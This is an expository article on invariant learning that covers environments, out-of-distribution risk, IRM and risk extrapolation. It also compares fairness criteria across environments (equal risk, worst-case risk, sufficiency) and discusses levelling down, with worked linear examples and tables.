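# Risk and fairness across environments in invariant learning

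## Environments, risk and invariant prediction

Invariant learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with prediction in settings that did not supply the training data. Its methods take data from several sources, such as hospitals, online forums or successive years, track which source each record came from, and use the differences between sources to find patterns that should hold in new ones. The idea came from causal statistics. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned it into an objective for training neural networks, and much of the later work builds on or criticizes that paper.

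Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) demonstrated the practical problem in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They took photographs from twenty motion-triggered wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and trained an image classifier on those from ten of the cameras. The classifier misidentified 19% of the animals in new photographs from those ten cameras and 41% in photographs from nine others. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high for the other cameras. The mix of species was similar in both sets and probably does not explain the gap. The classifier is old, but *WildIng* (2026) still uses these photographs, alongside a set from the African savanna, to test whether models carry over from one region to another.

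### Environments and risk

An environment is a source of data, or a condition under which data are collected, with its own joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y. Examples include a single wildlife camera and a single hospital. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, give subpopulations, experimental conditions and time periods as typical cases. Many papers call an environment a "domain".

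A loss function ℓ puts a number on how bad a single prediction is. For a predicted quantity the usual choice is the squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E_e[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

where E_e means the average over the data of environment e. The average risk is the weighted mean of these numbers over the training environments, with weights that usually follow the number of examples from each. Ordinary training pools all the data and minimises the average loss on it. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it makes no use of the information about where each example came from.

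Practitioners often destroy information about which environment the data came from before training starts. The makers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of handwriting. Shuffling makes test scores look good, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that it is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us".

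What a user in a new hospital cares about is a different quantity, the out-of-distribution (OOD) risk:

R_OOD(f) = the maximum of R_e(f) over all e in E_all

E_all is the set of all environments where the predictor might be used, including those that contributed no data. The training data come only from a smaller set, E_tr.

Nobody can measure the OOD risk during training, even with more data from the same sources. Zhao (2026) gives the simplest form of the argument in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Suppose a new hospital admits a kind of patient absent from the training records, and consider two worlds with identical training records in which these patients have opposite outcomes. A learning algorithm receives the same data in both worlds, so it returns the same predictor, which must be wrong about the new patients in at least one of them. The training environments also supply only finitely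 many examples, which is why Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, calls the problem "doubly underspecified".

Any claim about OOD risk therefore depends on an assumption about what E_all contains. A set that is too wide includes environments with arbitrary outcomes, where every predictor fails, while one that is too narrow leaves out the change that actually happens. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the inputs to change in any way, and mention switching off the Sun as an example. They require the outcome's expected value given its direct causes to stay the same in every environment, and its noise to stay within a finite range.

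### Three ways in which environments differ

Freni and colleagues write the outcome in environment e as Y = f_e(X) + noise, where f_e(X) is the expected outcome for given inputs and the noise averages zero with variance σ_e². Under squared error the risk then splits into two parts:

R_e(f) = σ_e² + E_e[ (f_e(X) − f(X))² ]

A difference between environments can enter this formula at three places.

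Environments can differ in their inputs. For example, one hospital may treat mostly old patients and another mostly young ones, while the same symptoms point to the same illness in both. The function f_e is then the same for both hospitals, and only the patients over whom the second term averages differ. A flexible enough predictor can fit both hospitals, but a rigid one, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relation, can fit one group better only by fitting the other worse.

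Risk can differ between environments because of noise alone. For example, two clinics may record the same outcome, blood pressure after treatment, with one using a worn cuff. The best prediction rule is the same in both clinics, but its risk is higher in the one with the worn cuff by exactly the difference in the noise variance σ_e². This difference is irreducible error, which no predictor can remove.

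Environments can also differ in how inputs relate to the outcome, which is called concept drift. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, give the example of language, where the same expression has different connotations in different communities. A word that is an insult on one forum may be a friendly greeting on another. The two forums have different functions f_e, and a single f cannot match both unless the forum can be identified from the input.

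Real environments usually mix all three, and it is impossible to tell from a high risk alone which of them caused it. This accounts for much of the difficulty in comparing risks across environments. For example, a predictor that does badly in one hospital may have learned the wrong rule for that hospital, or the hospital's records may just be noisy.

### Spurious features

The field's standard example is recognising cows in photographs. Beery and colleagues tested a commercial image recogniser, which labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture correctly and with near certainty. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. Arjovsky and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment in which most cows in the training set stand on grass and most camels stand on sand. A network can classify most of these pictures correctly by separating green ones from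 beige ones, but it will then fail on a cow at the beach.

In Lopez-Paz's account, a network can reach zero training error without learning anything about the shape of a cow. It learns the colour rule for most pictures and memorises the few exceptions.

Grass is a spurious feature, meaning an input that helps to predict the outcome in the training data through a relation that does not hold in every environment. Variation between environments could reveal this. Suppose that 80% of the cow pictures from one country show pasture and 90% of those from another do. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries but differs in strength, whereas the link between cows and the features that make them recognisable presumably stays the same. Pooling the two sets hides this difference. If both countries had the same share of pasture pictures, there would be no difference to find. Zhao stresses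 that environments that all share a shortcut contain no evidence that it is one.

Strictly speaking, the shifting link between grass and cows is a case of concept drift, but it does not harm a predictor that ignores the background. Drift in the relation between the outcome and its causes is much harder to handle, because the informative features are then unstable. *Invariant Risk Minimization* rules out this second kind of drift with its assumption about E_all.

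### Invariant risk minimisation

An invariant predictor relies on features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, give a causal reason to expect such features. If environments differ only through interventions that don't change the mechanism producing the outcome, then the probability of the outcome given its causes is the same in all of them. A predictor that uses only those causes should still work under new interventions.

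For photographs no one can list the causes in advance. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for them indirectly. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. The combination is w∘Φ, "first Φ, then w". The training problem is:

minimise, over Φ and w, the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments

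subject to: for every training environment e, w minimises R_e(v∘Φ) among all classifiers v

The first line is ordinary error minimisation, and the second adds a new constraint. Suppose someone froze the representation and retrained a separate classifier on top of it in each environment. The constraint requires that no retrained classifier have a lower error in its own environment than the shared w. With squared error, the best classifier predicts the expected outcome given the features, so any feature value that occurs in two environments must have the same expected outcome in both. Background colour violates this constraint if green predicts "cow" more reliably in one country than in the other.

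Solving this exactly is hard, since each constraint contains a whole optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1:

minimise, over Φ, the sum over training environments of R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1‖²

In this version, Φ makes the predictions itself, and the classifier w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies Φ's output. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to w, which is how fast the risk in environment e would change if all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero, no small rescaling would help in that environment, and w = 1 is already the best choice there. The double bars and the square turn the gradient into a penalty that is never negative, so a positive gradient in one environment cannot cancel a negative one in another. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts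 against the error. At λ = 0 the method is ERM, and as λ grows, Φ has to come closer to satisfying the constraint.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear models, invariance across the training environments extends to all of E_all if there are enough of them and they differ enough from one another. The number required grows with the number of inputs, and two random halves of one dataset do not count as two environments. Lopez-Paz, one of the method's inventors, now says there is limited evidence that it beats ERM in practice.

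### A linear example

The standard illustration has one cause and one effect of the outcome:

x1 = random noise with variance σ²

y = x1 + further noise with variance σ²

x3 = y + noise with variance 1

x1 causes y, and y causes x3. (The effect is X2 in the original paper, but Choraria and colleagues number it x3 and keep x2 for a second cause.) The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, and the task is to predict y from x1 and x3 with a linear rule.

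On the training data, the effect x3 predicts y much better than x1 does, because x3 equals y plus a little noise, while x1 differs from y by an error of variance 10 or 20. In an environment with variance σ², the least-squares rule puts weight 1/(σ² + 1) on x1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) on x3. These weights depend on the environment, which is the mark of a spurious relation. Regression on x1 alone gives weight 1 in every environment. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, ERM learns the rule x1/16 + 15·x3/16, which has risk below 1 in both. Predicting y by x1 gives risks of 10 and 20.

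If a new environment sets x3 to one million, x1 and y don't change, but the ERM rule still multiplies x3 by 15/16. Its prediction is off by about 940,000, and its squared error is near 880 billion. The error grows with the constant, and E_all allows any constant, so every rule with a nonzero weight on x3 has unlimited OOD risk. An environment may also set x1 to any value, and y follows x1 one for one, so any weight on x1 other than 1 also makes the OOD risk unlimited. The only linear rule with a finite OOD risk is "predict y by x1", whose risk never exceeds the largest noise variance that E_all permits.

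The IRMv1 penalty also favors the invariant rule, which uses x1 alone. For the ERM rule, the gradient is about +0.59 in the environment with σ² = 10, where slightly smaller predictions would do better, and about −0.59 in the one with σ² = 20, where slightly larger predictions would. The two gradients cancel in the pooled data, which is why ERM settles on this rule, but the sum of their squares gives a penalty of 0.69. The invariant rule has zero gradient in both environments. The only other linear rule with this property always predicts zero, and it has a higher risk. The invariant rule has a summed risk of 30, compared with less than 2 for the ERM rule, so λ has to exceed roughly 41 before the IRMv1 objective prefers the invariant rule to the ERM rule.

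### Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built an image task with the same structure, Coloured MNIST, which later papers often use. It starts from the grey MNIST digits. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1. A random flip then reverses a quarter of the labels, so even a perfect reading of the shape gives the right label only 75% of the time. Each digit is then coloured red or green, depending on its label after the flip. Colour agrees with this label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and 10% in the test environment.

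Colour plays the role of x3. It is an effect of the label and predicts it better than shape does in both training environments, but its correlation with the label reverses in the test environment. The label noise is the same in every environment, which is convenient but rarely true of real data.

### Best on average, best at worst, equally good

The linear example is small enough to work out exactly what different aims would select on the two training environments.

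| Aim | Rule for predicting y | Risk at σ² = 10 | Risk at σ² = 20 | OOD risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average risk | x1/16 + 15·x3/16 | 0.918 | 0.957 | unlimited |
| Lowest risk in the worse environment | x1/21 + 20·x3/21 | 0.930 | 0.952 | unlimited |
| Same risk in both environments | x3 | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| Invariance | x1 | 10 | 20 | finite |

Each aim leads to a different rule. Only predicting y from x3 alone makes the risks in the two environments exactly equal, but it raises both above their levels under ERM. The invariant rule treats the environments alike in that it applies the one correct relation to both, yet its risk is twice as high in one as in the other, purely because of noise. Whether that is unfair depends on the notion of fairness used.

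The numbers in the first three rows are close together, but in general they need not be. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) points out that lowering the risk in the environment that already has the lowest one makes the risks less alike, so reducing risk can conflict with equalising it. The predictor that is best on average, the one that is best in the worst environment, and one that is equally good everywhere need not be the same. The question is when they differ, and what is lost by choosing one over the others.

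## What fairness across environments can mean

Research on fairness in machine learning mostly compares demographic groups, such as women and men. Its definitions carry over to environments almost unchanged, because a demographic group can be treated as an environment. Three of them matter for invariant learning: the risk is the same in every environment, the largest risk across environments is as low as possible, or a given score means the same thing in every environment. A predictor can satisfy one of these definitions perfectly and fail another badly, although some papers treat two of them as nearly equivalent.

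### Equal risk

A predictor f has equal risk if R_e(f) is the same in every environment. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, call such a predictor perfectly fair. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, equal risk means equal error rates.

Exact equality is out of reach with finite data, so they also measure how far the risks are from being equal, for instance by their standard deviation. Invariant learning usually takes the variance:

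V(f) = (1/N) · Σ_e (R_e(f) − mean risk)²

N is the number of environments, and the mean risk is the unweighted average over them. With two environments, V is a quarter of the squared difference between their risks.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* traces equal risk to Williamson and Menon and also to Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*. The 2018 definition is narrower, though. It compares two groups, a and b, only on the examples whose true label is positive:

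|L⁺_a(f) − L⁺_b(f)| ≤ ε

where L⁺_a(f) is the average loss on the positive examples of group a, and ε is the gap that the user will tolerate. If the loss counts mistakes and ε is zero, this is equal opportunity, an older criterion that requires the same true positive rate in both groups.

Suppose two branches of a bank each turn away 10% of the applicants who would repay, but one lends to 5% of those who would default and the other to 40%. The criterion of Donini et al. holds, but the second branch has a much higher error rate if both have the same mix of applicants. Donini et al. also mention an extension that applies the same condition to negative examples. Even then, the overall risks can differ, because one environment may have more positives than the other.

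### The lowest worst risk

The second notion ignores gaps and looks only at the environment with the highest risk. A predictor is fair in this sense if no other predictor in the class has a lower value of

max over e of R_e(f)

The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, whose maximin principle is to judge an arrangement by the position of its worst-off members. Williamson and Menon connect it to ordinary training through conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst part of a distribution. With ten equally weighted groups, CVaR at level 0.8 is the average of the two largest group risks. At level 0 it is the average over all ten, which ordinary training minimises if the groups are equally large. As the level approaches 1, it becomes the largest group risk.

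The worst risk can be low even when risks differ widely between environments, since an environment is not penalized for doing far better than the worst one. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes a related criterion, bounded group loss, which sets the same upper limit on every group's risk. Its proponents recommend it because it does not lower performance for every group to match the one that is hardest to predict, as requiring equal accuracy can.

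### Group sufficiency and multi-calibration

Group sufficiency concerns the meaning of a score. It holds if, for every score s that occurs in two environments e and e′,

E[y | f(x) = s, e] = E[y | f(x) = s, e′]

Someone who knows the score then learns nothing more about the expected outcome by finding out which environment the example came from.

*Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a failure of sufficiency with a score that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. At the same score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

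A score can be sufficient and still be unfair by another standard. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that its false positive rates differed between black and white defendants. The company behind COMPAS answered that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at nearly the same rate. Both sides were right about the numbers. When groups reoffend at different overall rates, a score generally cannot satisfy both sufficiency and separation, which requires equal error rates given the true outcome.

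Calibration is a little stronger than sufficiency. A score is calibrated in an environment if the expected outcome at score s is s itself. A score that is always double the expected outcome is still sufficient, because the error is the same in every environment, but it isn't calibrated in any of them.

Multi-calibration asks for calibration in many groups at once. Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, state it for environments. A predictor is α-multi-calibrated if

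|E_e[ y − f(x) | f(x) = s ]| ≤ α for every score s and every e in E_all

The original version of multi-calibration, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, covers a large collection of groups that may overlap, such as women, people over 60 and women over 60. Li and Zhang point out that multi-calibration concerns the bias of predictions in each environment, whereas the risk combines bias and variance. Calibrated predictors can therefore have very different risks.

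The IRM constraint corresponds to sufficiency. With squared error, a classifier that is optimal in every training environment gives a score that is calibrated in each of them. Zhao and colleagues use the same link to sufficiency for classification. The size of the risks does not appear in the constraint.

### Why ordinary training tends towards sufficiency

One might expect that sufficiency has to be imposed during training. Liu and colleagues argue that ERM often delivers it as a by-product. They compare a score f with a benchmark, the prediction of someone who knows both the inputs and the group:

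f_B(x, e) = E[y | x, e]

The excess risk of f is its average risk minus that of the benchmark. The sufficiency gap is the average absolute difference between E[y | f(x)] and E[y | f(x), e], and the calibration gap is the average absolute difference between f(x) and E[y | f(x), e]. For squared error, Liu and colleagues prove that neither gap exceeds four times the square root of the excess risk.

The reason is easiest to see for calibration. With squared error, the excess risk is the mean squared distance between f and f_B. If half of the examples that f scores at 0.3 in one environment turn out positive, the benchmark averages 0.5 on those examples. f is then off by 0.2 on average, and each example adds at least 0.2² = 0.04 on average to the total squared distance. A predictor with little excess risk therefore can't be this miscalibrated on many examples.

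The excess risk can stay high because there is too little data, because the class of predictors is too rigid to come near the benchmark, or because the inputs do not reveal the environment when the environment matters. More data or a larger network helps with the first two problems. Neither helps with the third, which is concept drift, as with the two forums that use one word differently. The guarantee is also weaker for a small environment, because errors there barely change the average.

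In experiments on census incomes and on defendants in Broward County, Florida, Liu and colleagues found that ERM scores were fairly close to sufficient and calibrated for many groupings. This held even when the score did not use the group as an input. They also show that in the worst case no other learning method gets substantially closer to calibration from the same data.

The result covers only the environments in the training pool. In the linear example with one cause and one effect, the ERM rule is almost sufficient across the two training environments, since y averages 9.85 in one and 10.08 in the other when the rule predicts 10. But its OOD risk is unbounded.

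### Two environments with different noise

A small example separates the three notions. In both environments y = x + noise, where x and the noise are independent and average zero. Only the variances differ:

environment 1: x has variance 4, the noise has variance 1

environment 2: x has variance 1, the noise has variance 4

The predictor is f(x) = bx, with a single number b to choose. Its error is y − bx = (1 − b)x + noise, so its risks under squared error are

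R_1 = 4(1 − b)² + 1

R_2 = (1 − b)² + 4

| b | R_1 | R_2 | Average risk | Worst risk | Variance of risks | Expected y at score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 in both (the only score is 0) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.25 | 3.125 | 4.25 | 1.27 | 2s in both |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.25 | s in both |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | s/2 in both |

Both risks are lowest at b = 1, so this choice minimizes the average risk and the worst risk. It is also sufficient and calibrated in both environments, but its risk is 1 in one environment and 4 in the other.

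Setting R_1 = R_2 gives 3(1 − b)² = 3, which holds only at b = 0 and b = 2. At b = 0 the predictor always predicts zero, so its risk is the variance of y, which is 5 in both environments. At b = 2 it overshoots by as much as it undershoots at b = 0, so the risks are the same. In both cases, the risk rises from 1 to 5 in the first environment and from 4 to 5 in the second.

The last column shows that every choice of b is sufficient. The predictor that always predicts zero is even calibrated, since zero is the correct average in both places. Liu and colleagues warn that such a score, which predicts each group's average, satisfies sufficiency and calibration but is useless for telling individuals apart.

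*Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2021) defines group sufficiency, states that it "roughly equates" to equalising the risks across environments, and therefore measures fairness by the variance of the risks. The statement is wrong in the two-noise example, where sufficiency holds throughout but the variance of the risks ranges from 0 to 2.25 in the table. Among the table's rows, the variance is highest for the best predictor.

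Equal risk also does not imply sufficiency. In the linear example, using the effect x3 as the prediction of y gives equal risk across environments. But when x3 is 10, y averages 9.52 in one training environment and 9.76 in the other, so the rule is not sufficient.

To see when the two notions do agree, split the squared-error risk according to the score:

R_e(f) = E_e[ (E_e[y | f] − f)² ] + E_e[ Var_e(y | f) ]

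Here E_e[y | f] is the expected outcome given the score in environment e, and Var_e(y | f) is the spread of outcomes among examples with the same score. The first term is zero if the score is calibrated in e. The second term equals the irreducible error if the score also uses everything that the inputs reveal about the expected outcome. A predictor that meets both conditions has equal risk across environments exactly when the irreducible error is the same in every environment. If a calibrated predictor discards some of that information, the resulting loss must also match across environments.

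Coloured MNIST meets this condition because it is built with the same label noise in every environment, so a predictor that uses only the shape is sufficient and has equal risk across environments. The Gaussian experiment of Choraria and colleagues also has the same irreducible error in every environment, because each environment is a shifted copy of the others. Benchmarks like these can't show that sufficiency and equal risk differ.

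Real data probably violate the condition often, even without faulty instruments. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the irreducible squared error is p(1 − p). Suppose every patient in one hospital has a 50% chance of relapse. In a second hospital, half the patients have a 10% chance and the other half have a 90% chance. A score that equals each patient's true probability has a risk of 0.25 in the first hospital and 0.09 in the second, entirely because the mix of patients differs.

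### Levelling down

Moving from b = 1 to b = 0 is levelling down, which means making environments more equal by worsening some and improving none. Economists would object that b = 1 Pareto dominates b = 0. A predictor f dominates a predictor g if its risk is no higher than g's in every environment and lower in at least one. A predictor is Pareto efficient if nothing in its class dominates it. In the two-noise example, b = 1 dominates every other choice.

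A fairness penalty can produce levelling down quite mechanically. Suppose training minimises the mean of two risks plus λ times their standard deviation. For two equally weighted environments this is the same as

(1 + λ)/2 · (larger risk) + (1 − λ)/2 · (smaller risk)

At λ = 1, the objective equals the larger risk. Above 1, the smaller risk has a negative weight, so making the better environment worse lowers the objective. In the two-noise example, the damage outweighs the benefit until λ reaches 5/3, beyond which the minimum jumps from b = 1 to b = 0 or b = 2.

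Williamson and Menon rule this out with their monotonicity axiom, which says that if every group's risk falls, the overall measure must not rise. CVaR satisfies this axiom. They exclude the standard deviation from their approved class of measures on the grounds that it isn't convex. It is convex, but a large λ violates monotonicity.

If f minimises an average of the risks with positive weights, no predictor can dominate it, because a dominating predictor would have a lower average. Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization*, use this fact to classify training methods. They classify ERM as Pareto efficient on the training data, because it weights each group by its size. They also classify minimising the worst risk as Pareto efficient, which is right if only one predictor achieves the minimum. If several do, some may be inefficient. For example, predictors with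 risks (1, 4) and (3, 4) have the same worst risk, but the first dominates the second. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) requires both the lowest worst risk and Pareto efficiency, to avoid "unnecessary harm".

Levelling down also happens outside toy examples. Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three samples of American employment data, with men and women as the groups, and added a penalty for individual unfairness. On all three samples, strengthening the penalty moved the model well away from the efficient set, so another model would have served one sex better without hurting the other.

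*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines threshold optimisation, which adjusts a trained classifier's decisions for each group until the error rates match across groups. Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points both in the population and in the worst-off subgroup. This happened because the matched error rates have to be attainable for every group, so the group that is hardest to predict limits the others.

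Meta's advertising system is a deployed example, although it equalises who sees an ad, not predictive risk. Under a legal settlement, the company introduced a mechanism to reduce differences between groups in the delivery of ads for opportunities such as jobs. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the measured variance fell. The mechanism also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads, which the compliance metrics did not rule out.

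### The case for equality anyway

Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp made the levelling down objection in moral philosophy long before anyone applied it to classifiers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) summarises it as the claim that less inequality is not desirable if it requires lowering the better-off group to the level of the worse-off. Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several, so b = 0 may be better than b = 1 in one respect and still worse overall. This reply defends the value of equality without justifying the choice of the b = 0 predictor.

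A more practical argument treats the gap as a sign of a problem that someone could fix. Irreducible error is irreducible only with the available inputs. The clinic with the worn blood-pressure cuff could buy a new one, and its patients can fairly complain that nobody has. If predictions were equally bad for everyone, influential patients elsewhere might demand a fix.

The first half of this argument seems right, and it is a good reason to report the risk in every environment. But it does not justify training towards equal risk, which leaves the cuff unchanged. The political half rests on an uncertain empirical prediction. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) consider social change as one of several possible justifications for levelling down. They conclude that the field does not do the measurement and analysis needed to defend levelling down,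 and that it can rarely be justified in practice. They object most strongly in areas such as medicine, where accuracy is valuable to a patient regardless of what other patients get.

In the fairness literature, equal risk across the training groups is the goal. The argument specific to invariant learning is that equal risk may also be useful as a means. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses it to find predictors that work in new environments, on the grounds that a gap between training environments may widen under larger shifts. Pareto dominance does not refute this argument, because dominance depends on which environments are counted. In the linear example, every other rule in the comparison dominates the invariant rule on the training environments, but only the invariant rule has a finite OOD risk.

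A predictor that does worse on the training environments can be worth having, but it is doubtful that equal risk identifies the right one. In the linear example, requiring equal risk selects the rule that uses only the spurious feature x3. In the two-noise example, equalising the risks can't improve predictions in any new environment where y = x + noise, because b = 1 is the best choice in all of them. The paper on risk extrapolation acknowledges the underlying problem, which is that the method does not distinguish underfitting from inherent noise and can force equally bad predictions everywhere.

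Some ways of caring about the worse-off environment avoid this defect. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a performance floor for every group without constraining groups already above it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, based on what the group would get without any fairness requirement, so that levelling down is impossible. If ERM supplies the baseline in the two-noise example, only b = 1 meets it, with risks of 1 and 4. That predictor has zero regret in both environments, where regret is the excess over the lowest risk that any b can reach in an environment, so the two are already equal by this measure.

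## Making risks equal

Risk extrapolation (REx) is a training method that pushes a predictor towards equal risk across the training environments, in the hope that its risk will stay similar in new ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* introduced two versions of REx and proved that equalising the risks can reveal the causes of the outcome. The proofs assume that the outcome is equally noisy in every environment. If the noise varies, REx can reject the best predictor or favour one that relies on a spurious feature.

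### The two objectives

The simpler version, V-REx, adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

minimise, over f, the sum of R_e(f) over the training environments + β · V(f)

V(f) is the variance of the risks, and β is its weight in the objective. At β = 0 the objective is the sum of the risks, which ERM also minimises when the environments are equally large. If the largest and smallest risks differ by ε > 0, at least one of them lies ε/2 or more from the mean, so the penalty grows without limit as β → ∞. In the limit only predictors with exactly equal risks remain, and among these the one with the lowest risk minimises the objective.

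The other version, minimax REx or MM-REx, generalises worst-case training:

minimise, over f, the maximum over weights λ_e of the sum of λ_e · R_e(f)

subject to: the weights add up to 1, and none is below λ_min

At λ_min = 0 the maximum puts all the weight on the worst environment, which gives worst-case training. A negative λ_min allows negative weights. The maximum then gives λ_min to every environment except the worst and the remainder to the worst, so with m environments the objective equals

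(1 − m·λ_min) · (largest risk) + λ_min · (sum of the risks)

For example, if the risks are 1, 2 and 6 and λ_min is −1, the weights are −1, −1 and 3, and the objective is 15. As λ_min → −∞, the penalty for any gap between the risks again grows without limit, so the objective stays finite only if the risks are equal.

The "extrapolation" in the name refers to the negative weights. A mixture of two environments is itself an environment, and its risk is the weighted mean of the two risks. Negative weights extend this calculation to environments outside the range of such mixtures. In Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments. Weights of 8 and −7 give 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, which is the agreement in the test environment. MM-REx with λ_min = −7 therefore covers the test environment without training on its data. Swapping the weights gives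 an agreement of 160% and a disagreement of −60%, which no environment can have. The paper acknowledges that extrapolation can produce negative probabilities and leaves their effect on training as an open question.

It recommends V-REx for practical use, describing it as simpler, more stable and more effective. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected that V-REx does not follow from the idea of extrapolation, and replaced the variance with the standard deviation. With two environments, the mean risk plus c standard deviations is exactly the MM-REx objective when c = 1 − 2·λ_min. With more environments, the matching c depends on the predictor, so the equivalence they assert holds only approximately.

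### Raising a risk to close a gap

Because improving the best environment widens the gap between the risks, the two parts of the V-REx objective can conflict. A small increase in R_e changes the objective at the rate

1 + (2β/m) · (R_e − mean risk)

This rate is negative when R_e is more than m/(2β) below the mean. Making predictions worse in that environment then improves the objective, if the other risks don't change. With two environments, this happens when their risks differ by more than 2/β.

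Whether this is ever worthwhile depends on what happens outside the training environments. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, use a model that suits the question. It resembles the earlier linear example, but the noise in y stays the same:

x1 = random noise with variance s

y = x1 + further noise with variance 1

x3 = y + noise with variance s

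For a linear rule b1·x1 + b3·x3, the risk under squared error is

s · [ (1 − b1 − b3)² + b3² ] + (1 − b3)²

Suppose the two training environments have s = 1 and s = 3 and supply equal amounts of data. The risks are equal only if the square bracket is zero, which requires b3 = 0 and b1 = 1, the causal rule "predict y by x1". The table gives the rule that minimises V-REx for several values of β, and its risk in a new environment with s = 100.

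| β | Weight on x3 | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at s = 3 | Risk at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 11.6 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 6.8 |
| 1000 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| → ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As β increases to 16, the penalty raises the risk in the better training environment and lowers it in the worse one. At β = 16, the result is the same as with worst-case training. Above 16, the risk rises in both training environments but keeps falling at s = 100. Judged by the training environments alone, this would look like pure levelling down. The causal rule has lower risk than ERM in any environment where s exceeds 5.

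*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* found the same pattern with a neural network on Coloured MNIST. A penalty weight of 100 gave the lowest worst-case training risk. Larger weights raised the training risks but made performance more even across environments.

The table also shows that a variance penalty works slowly as β grows. Even at β = 1000, the rule puts some weight on x3, so its risk is unbounded if s is. In that case, the OOD risk is finite only when the risks are exactly equal, which no finite β achieves here.

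### From equal risks to causes

The result may be specific to the linear model. The general argument that making risks equal across environments identifies the causes of the outcome relies on three premises.

The inputs must include all the direct causes of the outcome. Otherwise no predictor can reproduce the mechanism that generates it.

Environments must differ through interventions on the inputs. An intervention changes how an input is generated, for instance by fixing its value, but does not change the mechanism that produces the outcome.

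The outcome must also be equally hard to predict at every input. Interventions change which inputs are common, so if some inputs are noisier than others, even the true mechanism will have a higher risk where those inputs are more common. This is a strong premise, since for a yes-or-no outcome it means that the probability of "yes" can take only two values, p and 1 − p. Coloured MNIST satisfies it because the random flip leaves every shape with a 75% or a 25% chance of label 1, but hospital data with both clear-cut and uncertain cases do not.

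Under these premises, the causal mechanism has the same risk in every environment. Theorem 1 shows that, for linear models with squared error, the predictor with the lowest risk among those with exactly equal risks across environments has the causal weights. The theorem assumes that the training data contain three distinct interventions on each input, each fixing that input at a different value.

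The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that some weights are wrong. Of the inputs concerned, take the one that comes last in the causal order, x_j, and let α be the error in its weight. In an environment that fixes x_j at the value c, the prediction error is α·c plus a remainder. The remainder does not depend on c, because every input that x_j influences has the correct weight. The risk is therefore

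α² · c² + 2α · E[remainder] · c + E[remainder²]

This is a quadratic in c. A quadratic takes any given value at no more than two points, so three different values of c cannot all produce the same risk unless α is zero.

The linear model shows why two interventions are too few. If an environment fixes x3 at c, the risk of a rule with weight b3 on x3 is a constant plus b3²·c². Fixing x3 at 2 and at −2 gives the same risk whatever b3 is, so comparing the two risks can't reveal a nonzero b3. A third environment with x3 fixed at 5 does reveal it, because the risk there differs unless b3 is zero. At three interventions per input, a model with 100 inputs needs 300 interventions.

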